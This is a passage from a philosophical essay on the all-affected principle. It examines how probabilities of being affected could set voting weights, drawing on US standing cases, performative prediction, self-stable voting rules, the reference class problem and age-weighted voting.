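In a footnote in *Clapper*, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead. In *Standing Uncertainty*, Sand argues that courts should adopt this standard and interpret it in terms of expected value. A small chance of a grave injury could then count as much as a large chance of a slight one, as it does when votes are weighted by expected stakes.

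In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that a future injury can give someone standing to sue if it is "certainly impending" or there is a "substantial risk" of it, as quoted in Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2014). The Court gave no figure for a substantial risk. An anti-abortion group wanted to challenge an Ohio law against false statements in election campaigns before the state used it against the group again. The group could sue because it planned to make similar statements in future elections and had already been the subject of a complaint, according to SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014).

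In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can justify an order to prevent a harm, but that risk alone does not entitle anyone to compensation afterwards unless the exposure caused a separate injury, such as distress. A credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The other 6,332 argued that they had at least been at risk of the same treatment. The Court denied them damages by five votes to four. The majority compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver, arrives safely, and so has no reason to sue.

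So American courts come close to Rowe's view once the danger has passed, and closer to Hansson's while the harm can still be prevented. A vote comes before the outcome, so it is more like an order to prevent harm than like compensation. The Court's willingness to hear people before any harm occurs is therefore more relevant to voting than its refusal to compensate those who were at risk but not harmed.

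### From a right to sue to a right to vote

These cases show that an institution can recognise people as affected before anything has happened to them, without first deciding whether risk is itself a harm. They don't show that such people should have a vote. Standing allowed NRDC to argue that the EPA had broken the law, but not to help decide how much methyl bromide farmers could use. A needless lawsuit, like a needless comment on a planning decision, does less harm than a needless vote, so a court can reasonably grant standing for a much smaller risk than would justify a vote.

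A person turned away by a court may still be affected, because standing rules also exist to keep judges from taking over the work of elected politicians. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors lacked standing to challenge the regulation of an abortion drug they did not prescribe. The Court noted that some disputes may be left to the political and democratic process.

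That answer assumes that the people turned away have a vote. American citizens do, and they never have to prove an injury to use it, but a foreigner who fails the courts' tests may have neither a hearing nor a vote. Copying those tests to decide who belongs in the demos would also be circular, because the courts can be strict partly on the assumption that the demos is already in place.

The question may soon come up again in Copenhagen. Local politicians in the Swedish town of Kävlinge are looking into a new nuclear plant at Barsebäck, according to DK Havenergi's *Swedish politicians consider possible new nuclear power plant in Barsebäck* (2025). Under the Aarhus Convention, Danes would very probably have a right to comment on the plan, however small the risk of an accident, but they would have no vote on it.

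## Whether expected affectedness escapes dependence on the decision

A new plant at Barsebäck would put Danes at risk only if Swedes decided to build it. Whether Danes are affected therefore seems to depend on the very decision they want a say in. David Miller thinks this is likely for any question a group has to settle, and concludes that the all-affected principle is circular. David Owen and Arrhenius reply that people can have something at stake in a choice whichever option wins. If they are right, the next question is whether a *probability* of being affected can also avoid this circularity.

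### Comparing the options with each other

Arrhenius assigns numbers to Miller's case, in which group X chooses between a policy that harms outsiders (group Y) and one that does not affect them. Policy 1 is worth 10 to X and −10 to Y, and policy 2 is worth 5 to X and 0 to Y. The table sets everyone's starting point at 0 and adds a third group, Z, which loses 10 under both policies.

| Group | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Affected on the outcome reading | At stake between the policies |
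|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 5 | Under either policy | 5 |
| Y | −10 | 0 | Only under policy 1 | 10 |
| Z | −10 | −10 | Under either policy | 0 |

Miller compares the winning policy with how things stood before the decision (the outcome reading), so nobody can tell whether Y is affected until X has decided. Arrhenius compares the two policies with each other (the choice-situation reading), so Y has 10 at stake, twice as much as X, both before the vote and after it, whoever wins.

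Owen made a similar reply to Goodin's complaint that the principle identifies the voters too late. In a sentence Angell quotes, Owen grants that people can't know beforehand how a decision will affect them, but says they can know "that their interests will be affected in one way or another". This isn't quite true of Y on Miller's baseline, since policy 2 leaves Y where it was. Owen's reply works only if escaping a loss of 10 counts as being affected, so it depends on comparing the options with each other.

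Miller could object that this changes the meaning of "affected", since people would normally say that a town is unaffected by a dump built somewhere else. But the purpose of a vote is to let people protect their interests while the choice is still open, and at that point Y has more to lose than anyone. The choice-situation reading therefore seems better for deciding who should vote.

Angell defends the principle as an ideal rather than a procedure. This helps if a correct electorate exists but officials fail to find it. In the opening landfill example, however, no division of votes between the two farmers is right on the outcome reading, even in hindsight, so the principle needs Owen's reply even as an ideal.

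Z's case shows a drawback of the choice-situation reading. Z loses as much as Y could, yet it gets no say because the two policies are equally bad for it. This is partly reasonable, since a vote between them would be useless to Z and would only let it decide how X and Y fare. But Z needs a third option that spares it, and the choice-situation reading gives it no say over which options are offered.

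### What the probability includes

On the outcome reading, a person's probability of being affected has two parts for each option, the chance that the option wins and the chance that it would then affect the person:

p_i = Σ P(option k wins) × P(i is affected if k wins)

The sum runs over all the options, and its first part is the chance that each option wins. That chance depends on who can vote and how much each vote counts, which under probability weighting depends on everyone's p. So calculating p requires the voting weights that p is supposed to set, which is a quantitative version of Miller's circle.

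On the choice-situation reading, p_i is the probability that the options differ in value for person i. The only uncertainty is about what each option would do. Nobody has to predict which option will win, so the votes don't enter the calculation.

Arrhenius proposes matching influence to the probability that people's interests "are at stake", which suggests the choice-situation reading. But it is easy to use the outcome reading by mistake. In the earlier example of the coastal nuclear plant, everyone's probability included parliament's 80% chance of approving the plant, which belongs to the outcome reading. This didn't change anyone's share of the vote, because only one option affected anybody and the 80% multiplied every probability alike. Without it, the neighbour, the fisher and the city resident have probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.001. The choice of reading would matter, however, if voting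 required a probability of at least 0.5. The fisher would then qualify on the choice-situation reading but not on the outcome reading, where the figure was 0.4.

Voting shares depend on each option's chance of winning, but only if different options affect different people. This is normally the case when a region chooses a site for something.

### Two towns, a dump and a hospital

Suppose a region needs a waste dump and has two possible sites, one beside town A and one beside town B, which have equal populations. A dump has a 0.9 chance of affecting the town beside it and never affects the other. All residents vote to keep the dump away from their own town. Let q be the probability that the dump goes to A.

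On the outcome reading, each person in A has a probability of 0.9q of being affected, and each person in B has a probability of 0.9(1 − q). The 0.9 cancels when we convert these probabilities to shares of the vote, so A's share is q and B's is 1 − q.

Now suppose the region decides by weighted majority. If officials expect the dump to go to A with probability q = 0.8, they give A 80% of the votes, and A sends the dump to B. But then A was never going to get the dump and should have had no votes. If the officials correct their forecast to q = 0, B gets all the votes and sends the dump to A. If they correct it again to q = 1, A gets all the votes and sends the dump back to B, so the corrections never end.

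Only a forecast of q = 1/2 can come true. The towns then have equal votes and tie, and if a fair coin breaks the tie, the dump goes to A half the time. A forecast of 0.501 gives A a majority, and the dump goes to B for certain. If a chairperson from A breaks ties instead of a coin, no forecast comes true.

If the towns are choosing a site for a hospital, which each town wants, instead of a dump, the same rule has the opposite defect. Suppose officials expect A to get the hospital with probability q = 0.8. A then gets 80% of the votes and takes the hospital. If the officials raise q to 1, A gets all the votes and wins again, so the forecast is accurate. But a forecast that B will get the hospital would be accurate too. The rule therefore implies that whichever town people expected to get the hospital should get it, apparently just because they expected it. A tie at q = 1/2 is also consistent,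 but any small error tips the result towards one town.

The region could instead draw a single weighted ballot, as in the embankment example. A then gets the dump whenever the ballot comes from B:

q = 1 − q, so q = 1/2

That is a sensible answer, and it needs no special rule for ties. For the hospital, A wins whenever the ballot comes from A, so the equation is q = q, which every value of q satisfies. Forecasts of 0.37 and 0.99 would both come true, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either.

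Towns of different sizes complicate this. If A has three times as many people as B, its share of the votes becomes 3q / (1 + 2q). Under weighted majority, the towns tie over the dump at q = 1/4. A fair coin would then send it to A half the time, so the forecast is wrong again unless the tie is broken by a lottery that picks A a quarter of the time. With a single drawn ballot, the forecast for the dump is correct at q of about 0.37. For the hospital, each correction of the forecast now triples A's odds, so starting from q = 0.1, the forecasts run 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and on towards 1. They move towards A in this way unless everyone starts out certain that B will get the hospital.

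Threshold inclusion can work better. If everyone with a probability of at least 0.3 gets an equal vote, then any forecast between 1/3 and 2/3 gives both equal-sized towns the vote on the dump. They tie, and the coin toss makes q = 1/2, which is in that range. Unlike the weighted tie, this one isn't broken by small errors in the forecast. But a threshold of 0.5 would leave nobody in either town with a vote for forecasts close to 1/2, because each town's probability would be about 0.45.

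### When a consistent forecast exists

People have long worried that making a prediction can cause it to fail. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because the public may react to them. Grunberg and Modigliani asked in 1954 when a public prediction could still come true.

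They and Herbert Simon found an answer that uses a fixed point, according to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023). Let R(q) be the result when officials announce the forecast q. A fixed point is a forecast for which R(q) = q. If R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, then at least one fixed point exists.

Simon showed this with a graph that has the forecast on the horizontal axis and the result on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal. The result can't be below the diagonal at the left edge or above it at the right edge, so an unbroken curve from one edge to the other must touch the diagonal somewhere.

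Weighted majority makes the curve discontinuous. For the dump, the result is 1 for every forecast below 1/2 and 0 for every forecast above it, so the curve jumps over the diagonal unless a coin toss at 1/2 happens to put a point there. Drawing a ballot replaces the jump with a straight slope, which has to cross the diagonal. For the hospital, the slope lies along the diagonal, so every forecast is a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the guarantee that a fixed point exists to any number of towns, but there may be several, and the theorem gives no method for finding one or choosing among them.

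In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study the same problem in machine learning. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer will default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a predictive model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Retraining a stable model on that data would give the same model, just as officials at a fixed point would have no reason to correct their forecast.

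They proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the model's errors are measured by a suitably well-behaved function and the model's influence on the data is weak enough. The towns show why weak influence helps. Suppose each site also has a 0.1 chance of affecting the other town. With towns of equal size, A's share of the votes is then:

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

Each change in the forecast now moves the shares by only 0.8 times as much. If the region draws a single ballot for the hospital, an initial forecast of 1 leads to 0.9, then 0.82, then about 0.76, and eventually to 1/2, which is now the only consistent forecast, where before there were infinitely many. For the dump, the forecasts swing from 1 to 0.1 to 0.82 to 0.24 to 0.70 and also settle at 1/2. So the circle causes little trouble when the options affect mostly the same people. It is still a problem for weighted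 majority, because A has most of the votes whenever q is even slightly above 1/2.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, discuss an example with the same structure as the dump. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise, so no forecast is stable and retraining produces 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. They show that a learner can always avoid this cycle by choosing at random among several models. The mixture is stable in that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced, and this holds however strongly the predictions influence people.

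In the dump case, the officials would use a forecast slightly above 1/2 half the time and slightly below it the other half. A would have a bare majority on some occasions and B on others, and each would get the dump equally often. This is like the coin toss, except that it decides which town has the majority instead of breaking a tie. The forecasts would be right on average, but on each occasion the town with more votes would still send the dump to the town with fewer.

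Without randomising, a stable point may be hard to find even if one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-hard once the influence of predictions is even slightly stronger than the convergence result allows. Computer scientists take this to mean that probably no fast method works in every case. The proof concerns predictive models, but a region with hundreds of towns and dozens of sites could have similar difficulty finding stable voting weights.

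Finding a fixed point wouldn't make it fair either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that self-consistent predictions are always possible but can lead to bad results. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), a paper on self-fulfilling predictions, says that stability is sometimes a "vacuous guarantee" of how well a model performs. Stability is vacuous in this way in the hospital example, where a town with all the votes can truthfully say that it is the only town the hospital will affect, but only because it has all the votes.

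### Voting rules that survive their own use

Economists have asked a related question about constitutions. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule self-stable if a society that used the rule to decide whether to replace it would always keep it. In their model, a rule is the number of votes needed to change the status quo. Each voter has some probability of favouring change in a future vote, and prefers the rule most likely to give the result they will want.

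Some societies have no self-stable rule. In one example, three of five voters have a 1/2 chance of favouring change, the fourth has a 3/8 chance and the fifth a 3/16 chance. The first three voters prefer a rule that needs two votes for change, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four.

- If change needs four votes, the first four voters lower the number to three.
- If it needs three, the first three voters lower it to two.
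- If it needs two, the fourth and fifth voters have enough votes to raise it back to three.

All five members would abandon a rule that required one vote or five, so the society alternates forever between requiring two votes and requiring three, much as the forecasts for the dump do.

Other societies have several self-stable rules, just as the hospital has several consistent forecasts. In a group of 16 where 11 people nearly always want change and 5 nearly never do, rules that need 6, 12, 13 or 14 votes are all self-stable. Simple majority, which needs 9 votes, is not self-stable, because the 11 would use it to lower the number to 6.

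California's requirement that school bonds win a two-thirds majority was unstable because voters could change it by a simple majority. In 2000, 53.4% voted to lower the threshold to 55%.

Later work extended the idea to rules that give people different numbers of votes. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) credits Azrieli and Kim with identifying the self-stable weighted majority rules in 2016. In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Gafni (2025) finds that a rule's stability depends on what voters expect and on what they do when they are indifferent. If everyone is independently as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, and indifferent voters might vote either way, only dictatorship is sure to be stable. In Gafni's model of extending voting rights, a small ruling group and a much larger one can both be stable in the same society.

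Power can be self-stable, meaning that those who hold it would not give it up, even when the all-affected principle does not entitle them to it. If A held every vote on the dump, it would never agree to share them, so its control would be stable in Barbera and Jackson's sense. But A would send the dump to B, and on the outcome reading A would then have had no right to vote. A's control of the hospital decision would be self-stable and also consistent with the outcome reading, which is a good reason not to treat either kind of stability as proof that the right people are voting.

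Barbera and Jackson's remedy is a separate rule for changing the rules. A society that decides ordinary questions by simple majority but requires unanimity to amend that rule always has a self-stable constitution. For the two towns, the equivalent is to fix the weights by a method that doesn't depend on how the towns will vote.

### Ways of breaking the circle

The simplest method is to treat every option as equally likely to win. Each town then has a 0.45 probability of being affected, so the towns get equal votes on both the dump and the hospital. But the odds depend on how officials count the options. Listing two neighbouring sites in A separately would make A look twice as likely to be picked.

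Another method weights each person's vote by their highest probability of being affected under any option. The towns each get 0.9, so they again have equal votes. This method also doesn't require predicting the winner, and splitting a site into two doesn't change anyone's highest probability.

A third method is to forecast what the existing electorate would decide and calculate the weights from that forecast, without redoing the forecast under the new weights. Officials could base the forecast on polls and past votes. But the weights would depend on who already had power. If A controls the region now, officials would forecast that the dump will go to B, so B would get all the votes and send the dump to A. They would forecast that the hospital will go to A, so A would keep all the votes.

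| Method | A's share of votes on the dump | A's share of votes on the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds for each option | 50% | 50% |
| Highest probability under any option | 50% | 50% |
| Forecast from an electorate that A controls | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed point under weighted majority | 50%, with a coin for ties | 0%, 50% or 100% |
| Fixed point with one ballot drawn | 50% | Anything from 0% to 100% |

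Allocating votes by forecast therefore gives powerful groups fewer votes when the region is distributing something bad, but preserves their power when it is distributing something good. A group that dominates its neighbours could keep the hospitals and schools for itself even if the forecasts were honest.

Forecasters might also be dishonest. They are often paid by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which they normally do best by reporting what they believe. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that this can fail when the forecast influences the result, even if the influence is weak enough to leave only one fixed point. In the hospital example with some overlap between the towns, the only fixed point is 1/2, where the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead announces that A is certain to win, A gets 90% of the votes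 and wins the drawn ballot 90% of the time, so the expected squared error is only 0.1. A forecaster paid for accuracy therefore does better by making the result more predictable, even though this makes it less fair.

That leaves equal odds and the highest probability, which agree about A and B but not about everyone else. Suppose a third town, C, is the same size and lies downwind of both sites. There is a 0.5 chance that the wind carries the smell of the dump to C, and if it does, C suffers equally from either site. The three methods that don't forecast the winner give these shares:

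| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds for each option | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| Highest probability under any option | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Probability that the options differ | 50% | 50% | 0% |

C doesn't care which site the region picks. Yet equal odds would give C more votes than either A or B, which do care, and even the highest-probability method would let C decide, because A's and B's votes cancel each other out. Only the choice-situation reading leaves the decision to the towns with something at stake. It therefore seems the best solution, and the other two methods are useful mainly as approximations to it when each option affects different people.

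Officials do need more information, because they must judge both how likely each effect on C is and whether the effects would occur together. If each site instead had an independent 0.5 chance of affecting C, there would be a 0.5 chance that exactly one of them would do so, and C would deserve a sizeable say.

A critic might still find it odd to ignore the chance that an option wins. If nearly everyone expects the dump to go to A, B looks safe and A doesn't. Whether officials may take this expectation into account depends on the reason for it. If people expect it because B has more votes, the expectation can hardly justify how the votes are allocated. But if they expect it because engineers are 95% sure the ground at B is unsuitable, officials may take that into account, since no vote will change the ground. Even then, the towns get equal votes. The vote has only a 5% chance of making any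 difference to either town, so both probabilities fall from 0.9 to 0.045.

### Who chooses the options

Probability weighting can therefore avoid Miller's circle if p is the probability that a person has a stake in which option is chosen. But this takes the options as given, when somebody has to choose them first.

In an example from Arrhenius, the United States government can hold a nuclear test over the Nevada desert, where the fallout would harm only Americans, or beside the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. Americans hold a referendum and choose the border. On the choice-situation reading, leaving Mexicans out of the vote is plainly wrong, because they had as much at stake as anyone.

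Suppose, however, that officials drop Nevada beforehand and ask Americans only whether to hold the test at the border on a Monday or a Tuesday. The fallout would be the same on either day. Mexicans are now in the position of group Z, with a great deal to lose but nothing at stake between the options. Their share of the vote therefore falls to zero, which means the officials have removed them from the demos by shortening the list of options.

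Officials can also give more people a say by adding options to the list. If the region adds a site in town D that nobody would seriously consider, D's residents gain a 0.9 chance of having something at stake and as many votes as A or B. They can then decide whether A or B gets the dump. Calculating the weights separately for each pair of options, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey do, would prevent this, because D's residents have nothing at stake in the choice between A and B. It wouldn't help the Mexicans, because the option that would give them a stake is no longer on the list.

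A natural reply is that dropping Nevada from the list of options was itself a decision, and Mexicans had a stake in it. Arrhenius counts control over the options as a kind of influence, so the all-affected principle should apply to it. But the people who decide what goes on the list are also choosing from a list, so the same question arises about their choice. Arrhenius excludes people who would have had something at stake only in a different choice situation. This keeps the demos small, but it makes who gets a say depend heavily on which situation officials create.

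Removing all dependence on the decision and its agenda leads to Goodin's possibilism, which includes everyone whom any option on any agenda could affect. Lagerspetz thinks this is the only coherent version of the principle, but that it can no longer be used to draw boundaries. In *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, Owen moves from his reply to Goodin to the problem of specifying the set of options, and concludes that the principle has a more modest role. He argues that being affected gives people a claim to have a decision justified to them. In his view, being affected also helps determine who should decide whether to form a political community, but once a community exists, its demos should be the people subject to its rule.

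Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson would deny that the list has to come from a vote, since they think a decision can be democratic without being "democratic all the way down". This stops the regress but does little to answer the Mexicans' complaint. They object to being left out while officials arranged the options so that they had no stake, and their objection would be just as strong if the referendum about Monday and Tuesday were fully democratic.

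Hultin Rosenberg's version deals with the case better, because a government with the authority and capacity to test in Nevada can't exclude Mexicans by leaving Nevada off the ballot. But it makes the electorate much larger by including people affected by options that nobody intends to propose. Officials could give these people less say by multiplying each person's probability by the chance that the relevant option will reach the ballot. However, that chance depends on who draws up the list of options, so the circularity returns at the earlier stage of choosing them.

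The choice-situation reading can be applied at that stage too, provided people agree on which sites are possible. Suppose 40 equal-sized towns have suitable ground for a dump, and all vote on the shortlist with equal weight. Thirty-eight of them can agree to list only the other two, A and B, and then leave those two to decide between themselves. Everyone with something at stake has had a say at each stage, and nobody had to predict the result to work out who could vote. A and B may still feel badly treated, but their complaint is now about majority rule rather than the membership of the demos.

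## How the probabilities could be fixed before the outcome is known

On the choice-situation reading, officials have to estimate before the vote how each option would affect people, but nobody has to forecast which option will win. In the embankment example, each villager had a 0.2 chance of being flooded. A real river board would have to explain where that number came from and what kind of probability it was.

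### Four kinds of probability

The board could use an observed frequency. If floods reached 20% of the homes below similar embankments, a villager's probability of being flooded is 0.2. Anyone can check the count, but the method needs past cases, and there are none for the first reactor of a new design.

A physical chance is a feature of the world, like a radium atom's chance of decaying within a year. But officials can't find out a home's physical chance of flooding in time, just as nobody could have known the objective risk from the Barsebäck nuclear plant in 1975. If the laws of physics already determine where the water will go, every home's chance is either 0 or 1.

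A degree of belief is how confident a particular person is, so the board would have to choose whose confidence counts. If it used the villagers' own, a nervous villager would get a larger vote than a calm one next door, and everyone would have a reason to act nervous. If the board used its own, it would be deciding how many votes its opponents get.

The most suitable kind of probability is the one that the available evidence supports, whether or not anyone believes it. Villagers can ask to see the evidence, point out a mistake and expect the number to change. Engineers can also estimate this probability for a new reactor from the failure rates of its pumps and valves. However, people with the same evidence can disagree about what it supports.

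Choosing a kind of probability doesn't produce a number. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't solve the problem of individual cases, because the real difficulty is working out which objective considerations should constrain those beliefs. For the board, the obvious consideration is what happened to similar homes, so it has to decide which homes are similar.

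### The reference class problem

The same event can have different probabilities depending on how people classify it. This is the reference class problem, as Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, defines it. Suppose a villager's house stands on low ground but has raised foundations, and the board has these invented records of homes below similar embankments:

| Class of homes | Homes on record | Share flooded |
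|---|---|---|
| All homes | 1,000 | 20% |
| On low ground | 250 | 50% |
| On raised foundations | 200 | 5% |
| On low ground and raised foundations | 3 | 1 of 3 |

The villager could have 0.2, 0.5, 0.05 or 0.33 of a vote, and each figure comes from an accurate count. The last class fits the house best, but it contains only three homes, and one flood in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%. If the board also considered the soil, the drains and the age of the walls, the class would soon contain only the villager's own house, which has no record.

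People usually associate this problem with defining probability as frequency, but Hájek argues that versions of the other main interpretations have their own forms of it, including those that treat probability as a physical tendency, a degree of belief or a logical relation to evidence. One response is that a probability is always relative to a description, so the house can have a 0.5 chance as a low-lying home and a 0.05 chance as a raised one without contradiction. That may be right, but the board still has to choose one number to print on the ballot.

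*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making predictions about many people at once helps to reduce the problem, although statistical tools can't solve it for one individual. Suppose two formulas disagree about 10,000 homes, one giving each a 0.6 chance of flooding and the other 0.5. If records show that 5,200 of them flooded, the second formula was much closer, but the record of a single house couldn't settle a disagreement about that house's chance of flooding.

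The village's total is also more stable than its residents' shares. If 125 of the 500 villagers live on low ground and have a 0.5 probability of being affected, and the other 375 have a probability of 0.1, the village gets 62.5 + 37.5 = 100 votes. It would also get 100 votes if everyone's probability were 0.2. A finer classification moves votes between neighbours, but not between the village and the hamlet, as long as the rates are accurate for the village as a whole. This is a reason to give seats to groups instead of fractional votes to individuals.

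### Equal odds and the counting of options

Without any records, officials might treat every possibility as equally likely, but the odds would then depend on how they divide up the possibilities. If either town A or town B might get the dump and there is one plan for each, B's chance is 1/2. If someone splits A's plan into two variants, with the gate on the north or south side, there are three plans and B's chance falls to 1/3.

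| Plans on the list | A's chance | B's chance | A's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in A, one in B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| Two in A, one in B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 67% |
| Nine in A, one in B | 9/10 | 1/10 | 90% |

A can therefore gain votes by proposing more dumps on its own land. It runs little risk, because a united A could use its majority to reject all of them. The same trick works against thresholds. If a dump has a 0.9 chance of affecting the town beside it and a vote requires a probability of at least 0.4, both towns qualify at first, with 0.45 each. After the split, B's probability falls to 0.3, so it loses its vote.

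Officials could count towns instead of plans, but then a town might divide itself into districts. The choice-situation reading avoids this trick, but it doesn't help when nobody knows what an option would do. Suppose a new kind of factory might harm the people nearby. If the possibilities are listed as "harm" and "no harm", equal odds make the probability of harm 1/2. If they are listed as "harm to the lungs", "harm to the skin", "harm to the water" and "no harm", it is 3/4, although nobody has learned anything about the factory.

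Equal odds are reasonable when there is some evidence for them, such as the symmetry of a die. Without such evidence, assigning equal odds lets whoever writes the list of possibilities control the probabilities.

### Votes weighted by age

Death rates are among the best-measured probabilities, so age-weighted voting is a favourable test of the idea. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed giving younger people's votes more weight, very roughly in proportion to life expectancy, to encourage governments to look further ahead. In the version quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Age-Weighted Voting?* (2019), the votes of people aged 18 to 27 would have a weight of six.

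Suppose a country is choosing a coastal defence plan whose effects will begin in thirty years and reach everyone then alive. The US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* shows how many of 100,000 newborns of each sex would still be alive at each age if death rates stayed at their 2023 levels. Of the boys, 98,709 reach 20 and 91,126 reach 50. A man of 20 therefore has a 91,126 / 98,709 = 0.923 chance of living another thirty years.

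| Age at the vote | Men's chance | Women's chance | Average | Weight if a 20-year-old has 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.923 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.557 | 0.678 | 0.618 | 0.66 |
| 75 | 0.0012 | 0.0034 | 0.0023 | 0.0024 |

The averages are calculated assuming equal numbers of men and women. If each 20-year-old had one vote on this decision, a thousand 75-year-olds would have fewer than three votes in total.

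Even these numbers involve a forecast, because nobody will actually face the death rates of 2023 for the rest of their life. If medicine improves, the table gives older people too little weight. Still, the error is probably small compared with the effect of choosing a different date:

| Age at the vote | Chance of being alive in 4 years | In 10 years | In 30 years | Average years of life left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
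| 20 | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.942 | 59 |
| 50 | 0.982 | 0.942 | 0.618 | 32 |
| 75 | 0.872 | 0.612 | 0.002 | 12 |

A 75-year-old should have about 87% of a young person's vote on a policy that takes effect in four years, 62% if it takes ten, and almost nothing if it takes thirty. No single set of age weights can be right for an election that covers all three kinds of policy.

The last column measures how long a policy would affect someone, which is part of the stake, not the probability. A 75-year-old is almost as certain as anyone else to be affected by a tax that starts tomorrow. Weighting by probability would give everyone nearly the same vote on that tax, while weighting by years left would give the 20-year-old nearly five times as much say as the 75-year-old. Proposals like MacAskill's therefore depend on expected stakes, not on probability alone.

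Some earlier proposals went much further. In a 1970 essay quoted in Philippe Van Parijs's *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice* (1999), Douglas Stewart argued that everyone should lose the vote at retirement or at 70, whichever came first. He thought it made no sense to give a vote to people "actuarially unlikely to survive" the politicians they helped elect. But at 2023 death rates, a 70-year-old has about a 92% chance of surviving a four-year term. Death within four years becomes more likely than survival only at 89 for men and 91 for women.

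### How long a decision lasts

Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, argues for giving people's votes gradually less weight as they age. Angell starts from the political philosopher Thomas Christiano's argument for equal votes, which is that everyone in a modern society has roughly the same stake in how parliament governs because people's interests are so interwoven. Angell replies that this holds only for people who live through the whole parliamentary term.

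That alone would affect few voters, since most people survive four years. But each parliament inherits laws and commitments that are hard to undo. Britain's departure from the European Union, for example, will limit the choices of many later parliaments. Young people will live with more of these consequences, so Angell concludes that they have more at stake in each election. Angell claims only a presumption in favour of age weights, and deliberately leaves open how fast votes should shrink with age. Depending on that rate, a 75-year-old in the table could have anything from most of a vote to almost none.

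Bengtson and Albertsen (2023), in *The Voting Rights of Senior Citizens*, reach a similar conclusion about people aged 70 and over. They think the all-affected principle supports giving most of them a lower weight in most decisions, but not taking their votes away, because they have interests in matters such as pensions, health care and the quality of retirement homes. If laws lasted only two years on average, lower weights might violate the principle. The life table supports this, since a 70-year-old has a 96% chance of living another two years.

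Bengtson and Albertsen also consider an argument for giving older people *more* weight. Voters can often reverse a bad decision at a later election, but older people have fewer elections left to do so. They have reservations about this argument because it ignores the elections in which older people have already voted.

Another difficulty is that people may have interests in what happens after they die, such as the welfare of their grandchildren or the survival of their town. If those interests last at least thirty years after death, everyone has a probability of 1 of being affected by the coastal defence plan, and age no longer affects anyone's weight. Angell answers that philosophers have not satisfactorily explained how an event after someone's death could harm the person who was once alive. Bengtson and Albertsen think it plausible that some interests outlive people, which would weaken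 the case for age weights without necessarily defeating it. Even exact death rates can't settle this, because the disagreement is about what counts as being affected.

Children are also a problem, because a newborn has about a 98% chance of being alive in thirty years, higher than a 20-year-old's. Angell would give votes only to people capable of living an autonomous life, which might mean lowering the voting age to 15 or below. The historian Samuel Moyn has suggested that the United States explore a mixture of weighted votes and proxy votes, according to the University of Bath's *An egalitarian answer to gerontocracy*. Parents might then cast extra votes for their children, but this would give the children's share of power to adults, who may want something different.

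### Sex, income and race

If officials may use age to predict who will be alive in thirty years, they could predict better by also using sex. A woman's vote on the coastal defence plan would then count for 4% more than a man's at age 20, 22% more at 50, and nearly three times as much at 75. In the earlier paper on life plans, Angell objected to Owen's proposal because it had this result, but Angell's own later proposal has it too if officials estimate each person's exposure as accurately as they can.

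Everyone of the same age could be given the average weight, regardless of sex. For 50-year-olds this means 0.618 each, instead of 0.557 for men and 0.678 for women. The age group's total number of votes would stay the same, so its influence relative to other age groups would not change. But using the average means knowingly overstating men's chances and understating women's. Anyone who defends it has to argue that fairness sometimes matters more than using all the evidence.

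*A Modest Proposal* (Arandjelović, 2023) begins with a simple formula in which the weight of a person's vote is life expectancy at birth minus their current age. If life expectancy is 78, an 80-year-old's vote has a weight of −2, so it would count against the party they voted for. But American men of 80 have 8.5 years left on average, and women nearly 10.

Arandjelović then replaces the national figure with a personal prediction made by machine learning. Because income and wealth strongly predict a long life, this would concentrate power among the affluent, who could vote for policies that benefited them further. The title and acknowledgements refer to Jonathan Swift, and Arandjelović "neither denies nor confirms" that parts of the article are a joke. Whether or not the proposal is serious, it shows that better predictions can make the distribution of votes much worse. People likely to die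 early because of bad housing or dangerous work would lose votes as a result, including votes on housing and work.

Angell has two replies. The first is to give everyone the same total voting power over a lifetime, an idea that comes from Goodin and Tanasoca's fixed budget of votes. Angell imagines two men, Art and Bart, with 100 votes each. Art will live through five elections and Bart through four, and both have less at stake in each election than in the one before.

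| Election | Art's votes | Bart's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 40 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 10 |
| 5 | 6.7 | – |

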